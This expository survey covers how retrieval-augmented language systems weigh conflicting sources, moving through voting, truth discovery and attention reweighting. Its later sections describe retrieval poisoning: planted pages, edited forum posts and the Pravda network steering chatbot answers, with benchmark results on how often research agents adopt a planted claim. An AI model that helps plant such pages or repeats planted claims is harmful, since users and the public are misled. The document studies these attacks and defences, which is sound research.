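The preference is easiest to defend as a default when the passages give no better reason to choose, and much harder to defend when a model relies on the source's name instead of evidence it could read. Even as a default, it may be too strong or too weak. Schuster and colleagues used invented sources, which have no record of accuracy to compare it with, and Khan and colleagues did not measure how often the preferred publishers were right.

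How trustworthy a source is also depends on the claim. A fire service is a good source for the number of deaths, but a poor one for whether its own crews arrived late. The journal results suggest that models can match a source to a subject, but none of these experiments tested whether they trust an institution less when it is reporting on its own conduct.

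## How can a system weigh sources explicitly?

A developer can give the system a rule for weighing sources instead of relying on preferences the model learned in training. The simplest rule is a majority vote, in which the system chooses the value that the most sources give.

### When a majority vote works

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) sets out conditions under which the most common value is also the most likely to be true. The sources must be independent and equally accurate, their errors must be spread evenly across the possible false values, and each source must be more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. The last condition is easy to meet. If a question has ten possible false answers, a source only needs to be right more than one time in 11, because its errors are divided among the ten. On a yes-or-no question, it needs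 to be right more than half the time.

Sources often copy one another and differ in reliability, but a majority vote counts every copy and gives a careless website the same vote as a careful one. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention that a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy each spread across many sources.

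*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on 611 claims for which Google returned documents on both sides. A language model answered yes or no from each paragraph, and the majority answer was taken as the verdict. With each of three open models, the verdict was right for about 80% of the claims. But 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that always answered "no" would have scored 79.5%.

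### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate how accurate each source is and which claims are true, without knowing either in advance. They alternate between estimating which claims are true, with more weight given to the sources that seem more accurate, and using the results to update each source's estimated accuracy.

In the version by Dong and colleagues, a source has accuracy *A*, the probability that it gives the true value. When it is wrong, it gives each of *n* false values equally often, so it gives any particular false value with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how much one vote should raise the odds of a value. Taking the logarithm lets the system add votes instead of multiplying them:

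weight = ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

Suppose the fire service says 47 people died at Hartwell and has an accuracy of 0.9. Two newspapers, each with an accuracy of 0.6, say 30. With ten possible false values, the fire service's vote weighs ln(90), or 4.50, and each newspaper's weighs ln(15), or 2.71. The newspapers win with a combined weight of 5.42, and the method gives 30 deaths a probability of 69% and 47 deaths 28%. If one newspaper copied the other, only one of their votes should count. The fire service then wins by 4.50 to 2.71, and the probability of 47 deaths rises to 79%.

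The result depends heavily on *n*. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the exits were locked, has only one false answer, so two careless sources can easily agree on it by chance. The weights fall to 2.20 for the fire service and 0.41 for each newspaper, so it would take six independent newspapers to outvote the fire service. A death toll has many possible false values, but an early count is a much more likely mistake than a random number. Treating all false values as equally likely therefore gives the newspapers' agreement too much weight.

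The full method works in rounds:

1. Give every source the same accuracy.
2. Estimate which sources copy from which.
3. Add up the weights for each value, reducing those of likely copiers, and convert the totals into probabilities.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gave.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies settle.

A copier may contribute some values of its own, so step 3 keeps part of its vote. If copiers take a share *c* of their values from others, and *p* is the probability that one of two sources copied the other, the second source keeps 1 − *cp* of its weight. With *c* at 0.8, a 43% probability that one newspaper copied the other is enough to put the fire service ahead.

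### How shared mistakes reveal copying

The copy detectors described earlier compare the wording of articles, whereas Dong and colleagues compare the values that two sources give across many questions. Two accurate sources will often agree because there is only one truth, but two independent sources should rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose sources err 20% of the time, each question has ten possible false values, and copiers copy 80% of what they publish. Each true value that two sources share multiplies the odds that one copied from the other by 1.2. Each shared false value multiplies them by about 40, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2. If the odds start at 1 to 4, ten shared true values raise them to about 1.5 to 1, while two shared false values raise them to about 400 to 1.

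Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only Source 1 is right about all of them. Source 4 copied Source 3, and Source 5 copied it with some errors.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
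| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. Discounting the copies corrects the answers for DeWitt and Halevy, but not for Carey. The three original answers for Carey have one vote each, and the copies still add a small part of a vote to the wrong one, BEA. When the method also weighs the accuracy of each source, the correct answer, UC Irvine, overtakes BEA in the fourth round. Over 11 rounds, the estimated accuracy of Source 1 rises from 0.52 to 0.97, and that of Source 3 falls from 0.53 to 0.40.

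The researchers also tested the method on 877 online bookstores, which often listed different authors for the same computer science book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighing by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar author lists supporting each other | 89% |

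Weighting sources by accuracy can make results worse if the system ignores copying. In a simulation where most sources were copiers, accuracy weighting did worse than a majority vote. Copiers agree with each other, so they look accurate, and the system gives them more weight.

The method is circular because it has to identify the truth to recognise shared mistakes, and has to recognise copying to identify the truth. If it accepted the majority answer in the first round, a widely copied mistake would count as true, and sharing it would not suggest copying. Dong and colleagues therefore allow for copying from the start, but this doesn't always work. In another simulation, ten independent sources were wrong 90% of the time and nine others copied one of them. The independent sources rarely agreed, so the copied values still had slightly more support after the discount for copying. The method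 then rated the copiers as more accurate and gave them more weight each round. Adding more independent sources solved the problem. But if most sources make the same mistake for some other reason, such as relying on the same faulty manual, nothing in their answers distinguishes the mistake from the truth.

The method also needs sources that answer many of the same questions. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had at least ten books in common. The Hartwell passages answer a single question, so they can't show which sources copy from others or which are usually right. A RAG system would have to build records of copying and accuracy in advance.

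### Reliability-aware voting

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates how reliable each source is without human fact-checking. Before the system is put into use, a language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately, or indicates that the source doesn't contain the answer. The system groups answers that entail each other and takes a vote. It then scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, gives higher-scoring sources more weight, and repeats the vote.

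RA-RAG gives each source's vote a weight of *N* × reliability − 1, where *N* is the number of sources. In one test, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. A majority vote picked 2018, but the correct answer was 2017. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources for 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and that of the source for 2017 at 0.89. The votes for 2018 therefore weigh 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48, while the single vote for 2017 weighs 4.34.

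To answer a user's question, RA-RAG starts with the most reliable source and stops once four sources have given relevant answers. With 1,000 simulated sources, GPT-4o mini answered 76.8% of questions correctly this way and needed about nine model calls per question. Consulting all 1,000 raised accuracy only to 78.0%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News:

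| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims that fact-checks found true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
| A breaking-news account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but politicians' claims are an easy case because news sites and fact-checkers write about them so often. The claims also came from PolitiFact, which chooses ones that seem to need checking, so the figures don't describe everything these politicians say. Hwang and colleagues expect more difficulty on specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable account can suddenly publish falsehoods if someone hacks it.

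RA-RAG doesn't give copies less weight. If it treated the publishers of P1, P2 and P3 as separate sources, the news agency's figure would get three votes. The reprints would also agree with each other on the test questions, which could raise all three publishers' reliability scores.

### Changing what the model attends to

Voting works for short answers that a system can compare. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how much each passage influences the model as it generates text. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In certain heads, CrAM multiplies the attention on each passage by that passage's credibility score, then rescales the results to add up to one.

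To choose the heads, the researchers gave the model questions with one false passage among accurate ones. They reduced attention to the false passage one head at a time and measured how far the probability of the wrong answer fell. CrAM adjusts the heads with the largest effect.

The table shows the share of trivia questions that each of three models answered correctly. In the last three columns, the models received one false passage alongside four Wikipedia passages.

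| Model | Wikipedia passages only | False passage added | Credibility scores in the prompt | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

One false passage roughly halved the models' scores, and CrAM recovered nearly all of the loss. Stating the passages' credibility ratings in the prompt helped Llama 3, hardly helped Qwen, and made Llama 2 worse. These tests used perfect ratings, 10 for every accurate passage and 1 for every false one, but CrAM also beat the alternatives when GPT-3.5 supplied the ratings. Some of the false passages revealed the right answer by denying it, such as one stating that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not Röntgen.

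CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest-rated passage gets zero and the highest gets one. If two passages scored 9.0 and 8.5, the selected heads would give the second one no weight. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside developers can't use it with most commercial models.

### Adding publisher ratings

A system can also use ratings that people have already made. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each type of source a fixed reliability value and multiplies the search score by it. Ge and colleagues compared several ways to use ratings and background from the website Media Bias/Fact Check: removing documents from low-rated publishers, adding the rating to each paragraph's relevance score, and placing a description of the publisher beside each paragraph given to the model.

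The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims, so a system can't score well by always answering "no".

| Use of publisher information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove low-rated publishers | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add the rating to the relevance score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the publisher beside each paragraph | 68.0 | 73.1 |

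Publisher descriptions raised scores by about two points, while using ratings to rank paragraphs lowered them. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible publisher may not have the most relevant evidence, and that turning a description into one number loses information. When the models reasoned step by step, descriptions still raised Mistral's score from 71.5 to 73.9 but no longer helped Llama, whose score stayed at about 68. Adding automatically written descriptions for unrated publishers gave no clear further improvement.

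ConflictRAG, the system by Wang and colleagues whose conflict detector appeared earlier, scores individual documents instead. A language model rates each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system then gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. For example, if two documents both score 0.8 on relevance but score 0.9 and 0.3 on authority, relevance gets no weight because it doesn't distinguish them. The system picks the document whose scores are closest to those of a hypothetical document with the best score on every criterion.

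This method picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts that people had judged. Asking the language model to choose directly scored 78.3%, fixed weights 75.6%, equal weights 71.2% and random choice 53.4%. The method got about nine more cases right than asking the model did.

The weights are calculated from the model's own ratings of the documents. A criterion gets a high weight when the documents' scores on it vary, whether or not it predicts which document is right. The researchers acknowledge that the consistency criterion could also favour a mistaken majority. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%, so a system likely to retrieve many copies could probably leave it out.

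### Objections to ratings

The person or organisation that sets the ratings may be biased or poorly informed. Ratings also miss many problems. In Ge and colleagues' data, Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the sources that gave misleading evidence.

A system without explicit ratings still weighs sources, but in a way that nobody can inspect. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their beliefs more for popular sources than for unpopular ones, but no more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. Bigger and newer models were no better, although prompting models to assess reliability first helped. If a rating is published, the publisher it covers can dispute it and a developer can correct it. This is a good argument for making source ratings visible, but it doesn't show that any particular set of ratings is accurate.

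A single rating per source also ignores that expertise varies by topic. A system could rate each source for each kind of claim, but as *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* points out, those ratings don't exist on a large scale. Estimating them by cross-checking would work worst on specialised topics, where the differences in expertise matter most.

Well-known institutions make mistakes too. In the bookstore data, the ten stores that others seemed to copy most had an estimated average accuracy of 75%. A majority vote among those ten got only 58% of the author lists right, compared with 71% for all the stores. This is a reason to use ratings as weights rather than filters. With weights, several independent sources can still outvote a prestigious one, as the two newspapers did before one turned out to be a copy, whereas a filter would remove their evidence before the comparison.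 Weights don't help a survivor of the fire who has never published anything, because there is no record from which to estimate their accuracy.

### One model instance per document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that uses discussion instead of numerical weights. It gives each document to a separate instance of the same language model, which answers the question from that document alone. Another instance, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The document-reading instances then see the summary and can keep or change their answers. The process ends after three rounds, or sooner if no answer changes.

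Reading the documents separately keeps the system from overlooking a rare answer because another is more common. For example, if someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, several pages may give 1963 for the basketball player and only one may give 1956 for the professor of the same name. Both answers are right, but another page that gives 1998 is wrong. The aggregator should report 1963 and 1956 and drop 1998.

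The researchers compared MADAM-RAG with a single prompt that contained all the documents. One set of questions came with some false documents, another used ambiguous names, and a third combined both problems with irrelevant documents and differing numbers of documents supporting each answer. A response counted as correct only if it contained every correct value and no false one.

| Model and method | False documents | Ambiguous names | Combined |
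|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, single prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, single prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG improved every score, but the gains on the combined set were small, and at least about two thirds of the answers on that set were still wrong. The aggregator seems to matter more than the extra rounds of discussion. With Llama on the false documents, the aggregator added 19 percentage points and the extra rounds added 5.3. Accuracy dropped as the number of false documents rose from one to three, but it stayed above that of the other methods.

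MADAM-RAG has no information about which sources copied others, so P1, P2 and P3 would get three instances that all support the same figure. It is also unclear what evidence the instances use to reject a false document. The researchers made these documents by swapping a correct name or value for a plausible wrong one, so they read much like the accurate ones. The models may have relied on prior knowledge in some cases, which would not help with an event that happened after training. MADAM-RAG needs up to 21 model calls for six passages and three rounds, compared with one for a single prompt.

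### When to choose, update, report or abstain

Weighing sources makes sense only when the system must choose one of the conflicting claims. Databases have long used different rules for different kinds of data. *Data Fusion* (Dong and Naumann, 2009) describes taking a date of birth from a designated source, using the most recent address, and collecting all book reviews. Some conflicts are left for a person to resolve.

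ConflictRAG similarly picks the most credible source for factual conflicts, favours the newest source when the facts have changed, and presents all sides when opinions differ. On test questions with mostly artificial conflicts, it answered 71.4% correctly. Without the step that identifies the type of conflict, the system treated every conflict as factual, and accuracy fell to 63.5%. That step was right only 74.3% of the time and was least accurate on differences of opinion.

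Adding compatible claims and missing evidence gives a fuller rule:

| What the system finds | What it should do | Example from Hartwell |
|---|---|---|
| The claims can all be true. | Combine them, without suggesting a dispute. | The fire killed 47 people and injured 30. |
| A later observation replaces an earlier one. | Give the later one, and mention the earlier one if readers may have seen it. | Crews had found 30 bodies by Monday and 47 by Wednesday. |
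| The claims conflict, and one has much stronger independent support. | Choose it and name the source. | The fire service counted 47 bodies, and an anonymous blog says 60 without giving a source. |
| The claims conflict, and neither has much stronger support, or the question is one of opinion. | Report both, with their sources. | A survivor says the exits were locked, and the safety agency says they were open. |
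| No passage supports an answer. | Say so. | Someone asks who started the fire, and no source discusses it. |

"Later" should refer to when the observation was made, not when the page was published. If a newspaper reprinted P1 on Thursday, its page would be newer than the fire service's statement, but its figure would still date from Monday. A system that sorts pages by publication date, newest first, would rank the older count first.

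Whether a system should choose one value or report both depends on how serious a mistake would be. Truth discovery helps because it produces a probability for each value. In the example with two newspapers, 47 deaths had a probability of 79% after the system discounted the copy. That might be enough for a casual question, but a system that requires 90% before it states a figure as fact should still report both figures.

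Models struggle to abstain when they haven't been trained to do so. *From Evidence to Judgment* tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 736 questions, 128 of which had documents that couldn't support an answer. No model scored above 0.43 F1 for refusing with any of three prompts. The paper then trained the models on 862 examples, each containing a written assessment of every document, the type of conflict, and then an answer or refusal. After training, every model scored at least 0.82. Accuracy on answerable questions didn't consistently improve, so deciding whether to answer and deciding which claim is right appear to be partly separate skills.

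In the six original passages, "at least 30" and 47 are compatible, so under the rule the system doesn't need to weigh the sources against each other. It should answer that 47 people died, according to the fire service, and could add that early reports gave a figure of at least 30.

If the extractor had dropped "at least", the system would have to correct the error by weighing the sources. With an accuracy of 0.8 for all five publishers and ten possible false values, each vote has a weight of 3.69. The three votes for 30 would beat the two for 47 by 11.07 to 7.38. Removing the copies would leave a tie, with one vote for each number. The system would then choose based on the fire service's better access to the facts or the later date of its count.

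None of this would have helped much on the first day, because the news agency's report was the only original evidence. *VERA* (Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2016) describes such crises as a hard case for truth discovery, since very few observers can report at first and the system may know nothing about those observers. The best available answer on Monday would have been that the agency had reported at least 30 deaths, with the time of the report.

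## Can planted pages decide the answer?

Someone who wants a chatbot to give a particular answer can publish pages for that purpose, but methods for weighing sources mostly assume that publishers make honest mistakes or copy each other for convenience.

If the owner of the Hartwell factory wanted chatbots to report that the exits were open, the owner could publish a page devoted to that question. The page would be likely to rank high in a search, and its relevance might also make the model more likely to adopt its answer, as it did in the tests by Wan and colleagues. The owner could also put the claim on several sites, which a system that counts passages or outlets would treat as agreement. The pages could be made to look like trade reports or official notices, which many models prefer to a private individual's word.

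Security researchers call planting pages to manipulate a system's answers poisoning or retrieval corruption. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks that make a system give a chosen wrong answer and others that make it refuse to answer. One kind presents the correct answer as outdated, which exploits a sensible preference for newer information. Planted text can also contain instructions to the model (prompt injection), but a false claim in ordinary prose can be enough to do harm.

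### One wrong page among correct records

*DRNoise* (July 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much a single page can mislead a deep research agent. It has 100 tasks of ten kinds, such as ranking candidates or adding up costs. Each task comes with two chains of records that imply the same right answer, although no single record states it.

For example, one question was which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. A vendor list, certificate entries and delivery records together show that the answer is Brindle Components, and so does a separate chain of payment and gate records. The researchers then added a short trade-press review that named Orison Fabrication, and left the other documents unchanged.

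The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without the added page.

| Model | Correct without the page | Correct with the page | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
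| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well without the planted page. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it answered few questions correctly even without the page. GPT-5.4 also ran once in a different agent framework, MiroFlow, where its accuracy fell by 48 points, from 70% to 22%.

The test favours the planted page in one respect, because only the wrong answer appears in plain words. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 of the 100 tasks right with the planted page present, up from 12 in a single comparison run. On the open web, a false page usually competes with pages that state the truth, so the drop in accuracy may often be smaller. But GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer to 29 of the 81 questions it could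 otherwise answer.

The style of the planted page mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer in 84% of cases when the page was styled as a trade publication and in 83% when it was styled as an official audit report. The share was 54% for an anonymous forum post, but that post was also worded more cautiously, which may explain part of the difference.

### Missing the refutation, or finding it and not using it

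An agent can adopt a false answer because it never finds the evidence against it, or because it finds that evidence and doesn't use it. *DRNoise* separates the two in a formula:

*d* = (1 − *r*) δ₀ + *r* δ₁

Here *d* is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer, and *r* is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops searching. δ₀ and δ₁ are the probabilities that it gives the planted answer without and with a refutation, respectively. Suppose *r* is 0.3, δ₀ is 0.9 and δ₁ is 0.2. Then *d* is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Even if the agent never gave the planted answer after finding a refutation, *d* would fall only to 63%.

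The more steps a refutation takes to assemble, the more likely an agent is to stop early and accept the planted answer. If the refutation takes *m* steps, and the agent has a probability *s* of giving up before each one, it accepts the planted answer with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*. With a 20% chance of giving up before each of five steps, that is 67%. Allowing the agent more searches wouldn't help, because it has already stopped.

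GPT-5.4 searched less when the planted page was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It found at least one truthful record in every task, but a complete chain of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. Among the 68 questions on which it switched to the planted answer, it had found a complete chain for only 10. This suggests that incomplete searching was a large part of the problem, but the counts don't show exactly how large, because one record can be enough to refute a false answer without identifying the right one.

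The researchers also read three of the failed searches closely. In one, the agent stopped after two searches, before it had seen anything that ruled out the planted answer. In another, the question required a battery that was online in June, and the agent chose a branch even though it had found a record listing that branch's battery as under maintenance. In the third, the agent had found records that identified the right supplier. It had also seen twice that a shipment from the planted supplier, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06, but it still named that supplier. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate different failures, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

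GPT-5.4 could usually reason correctly once it had the evidence. When the researchers put all the original records directly into the prompt, it answered every question correctly without the planted page and 91 of 100 with it.

Telling the agent to check its work helped, by an amount that depended on the instruction:

| Instruction to GPT-5.4 | Correct with the planted page | Switched to the planted answer |
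|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 84.0% |
| Check the answer against the evidence and keep searching | 28% | 69.1% |
| Check summaries against the underlying records, and trust the records | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two underlying records before answering | 64% | 21.0% |

The two stronger instructions specified what kind of page to distrust, which a developer usually wouldn't know in advance. They could also lead to wrong answers when the summary is right and the records are incomplete. For instance, the fire service's total for Hartwell is more reliable than a partial list of victims.

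### Editable pages that agents keep finding

An attacker doesn't need a website, because anyone can add text to many of the pages that agents read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, May 2026) tested three open research agents running on GPT-4o mini with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages often came up for different questions on a topic, and one video appeared for 11 questions.

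The researchers then tested what would happen if someone added a sentence to one of these pages to promote an invented business or product. They changed the search results before the agent received them, so they put nothing false on the real web.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added text reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
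| The report named the invented item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Once the text reached an agent, its report named the invented item 38% to 51% of the time. In a separate test, the agents read whole Reddit threads, and the rate was still 30% to 53% even though the added text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The rate also depended on the topic, as agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service but seldom an invented cryptocurrency.

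After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already planting such text there, and they changed their rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated the attack on 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of cases, the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

In these attacks, unlike the one in *DRNoise*, no other page contradicts the planted claim. A conflict detector would find nothing, because an invented restaurant has no negative reviews to contradict the recommendation. Counting independent sources would show that the recommendation comes from a single comment, but so do many honest recommendations.

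It is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial agents. The researchers couldn't alter the search results of OpenAI's and Google's agents and considered it unethical to plant false text on the live web, so they could only compare the agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research, so some commercial agents may be much more exposed to planted pages than others.

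Simple defences had drawbacks. A filter for unnatural text would have removed the wrong passages, because the planted text was more fluent than typical forum posts. Comparing finished reports didn't reveal the attack either, since one added recommendation leaves most of a report unchanged. Blocking all user-written sites stopped the attack. The researchers argue that this makes reports worse, but their quality score for Co-STORM fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They note that the score may not capture the loss of first-hand experience.

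### The Pravda network

The best-known case of publishing aimed at chatbots is a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) describes about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing their own. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cited an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site.

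NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Moscow-based news network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. They also put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles and concluded that it was deliberately targeting chatbots, a strategy researchers call "LLM grooming".

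In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations were in answers to very specific questions that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce, and see little evidence of successful manipulation.

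A planted page is most likely to influence the answer in a data void, where no reliable page competes with it, whether or not its publisher chose the topic for that reason. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes material on all sorts of topics.

Later studies show how much the figures depend on the questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, an October 2026 report by the Global Disinformation Index, used questions built from data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. When they repeated it, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence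 for it.

Results differed for questions about an election. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election in October 2026. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to such sources. Most of these citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented topics, so a lack of reliable pages can't easily explain them.

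The factual answers were generally accurate, and citing a state source doesn't make an answer false. But the assistants rarely told readers who was behind a source. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used state media identified them as state media. The share of Russian-language answers with hostile sources ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's search to 57.5% for Gemini, so how a company selects sources matters as well as what is on the web.

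NewsGuard and GDI asked chatbots about claims that pro-Kremlin sites were already promoting, so their figures measure how chatbots handle such claims when asked, not how often ordinary users encounter them. The Latvian study comes closer to ordinary use, and it found that the Pravda network had a very small role.

### Defences with guarantees

Some defences limit what a few planted passages can do, whatever those passages say. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has a model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages. A planted passage can then affect only the answer from its own group. MADAM-RAG also reads documents separately, but it has no comparable guarantee.

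Voting gives the simplest example of the guarantee. Suppose a search about the Hartwell exits returns ten genuine passages. Eight say that the exits were locked, and the two ranked third and eighth say that they were open. Each planted passage adds a vote for "open" and pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten.

| Planted passages | Genuine votes left (locked–open) | Worst possible result | Is "locked" guaranteed to win? |
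|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–2 | 7–3 | Yes |
| 2 | 6–2 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 3 | 6–1 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 4 | 5–1 | 5–5 | No |

Planted passages can't change the winning answer if its lead among the remaining genuine votes is larger than the number of planted passages. But if most of the genuine passages are wrong, the system will still give the wrong answer.

For answers in free text, RobustRAG collects keywords from the separate answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer using only the common keywords, without seeing the passages. On a set of questions about recent news, this kind of defence answered 71% correctly with no planted passages. With one passage in ten planted, it could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions, whatever the planted passage said. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly with no planted passages and could guarantee none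 with one in ten planted. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all from 2023 or earlier.

Reading passages separately works poorly when the answer depends on combining them. In the supplier question from *DRNoise*, no truthful record is enough to give the answer alone. A model that read each record separately should abstain on all of them, so the only answer counted in the vote would come from the planted review. Larger groups of passages might help, but each planted passage would then corrupt a larger share of the votes.

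*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also gets an answer from each document, then uses an entailment classifier to find answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, and uses search ranking to choose between equally large sets. This works if highly ranked pages are more reliable. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on ranking because an attacker can manipulate it.

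*PRA-RAG*, the newer method by Tan and colleagues, avoids generating an answer for every passage. It forms many small combinations of passages, embeds them, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. For this to work, combinations without a planted passage must be in the majority. If *K* is the number of passages, *n* the size of each combination and *ε* the number of planted passages, the condition is

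C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ C(*K*, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* passages from *K*. Ten passages make 45 pairs. With two planted passages, 28 pairs are clean, but with three only 21 are, which is less than half. In a test with a fifth of the passages planted, the attack succeeded just 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of questions correctly.

The guarantee limits how far planted passages can move the combined embedding, but it doesn't ensure that the answer stays correct. Embeddings barely distinguish "30 killed" from "47 killed", so even a small movement could change the answer.

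### Many pages from one publisher

All these guarantees hold only if the number of bad passages is limited. Xiang and colleagues tested mainly with one bad passage in ten, and argue that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results from a trusted search engine. Tan and colleagues assume that planting large numbers of passages costs too much. Both assumptions are reasonable for a popular question with many good pages.

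The guarantees are much weaker against a publisher with 150 sites and nearly 10,000 articles a day. They count passages, so four pages from one publisher count as four bad passages. In a data void, there are few genuine pages to retrieve, so the publisher could supply most of the ten passages. A single long page can also supply several of them.

A better limit would apply to publishers or original sources of evidence. If the system grouped the network's pages before voting, they would share one vote, and the guarantee would hold as long as few publishers were dishonest. But the system would have to recognise which pages belong together. Comparing wording would miss many of the links between the Pravda sites, because they translate much of their material. A publisher can also hide who owns a site, or write each article separately. Separately written articles defeated the copy filter tested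 by Metales and colleagues.

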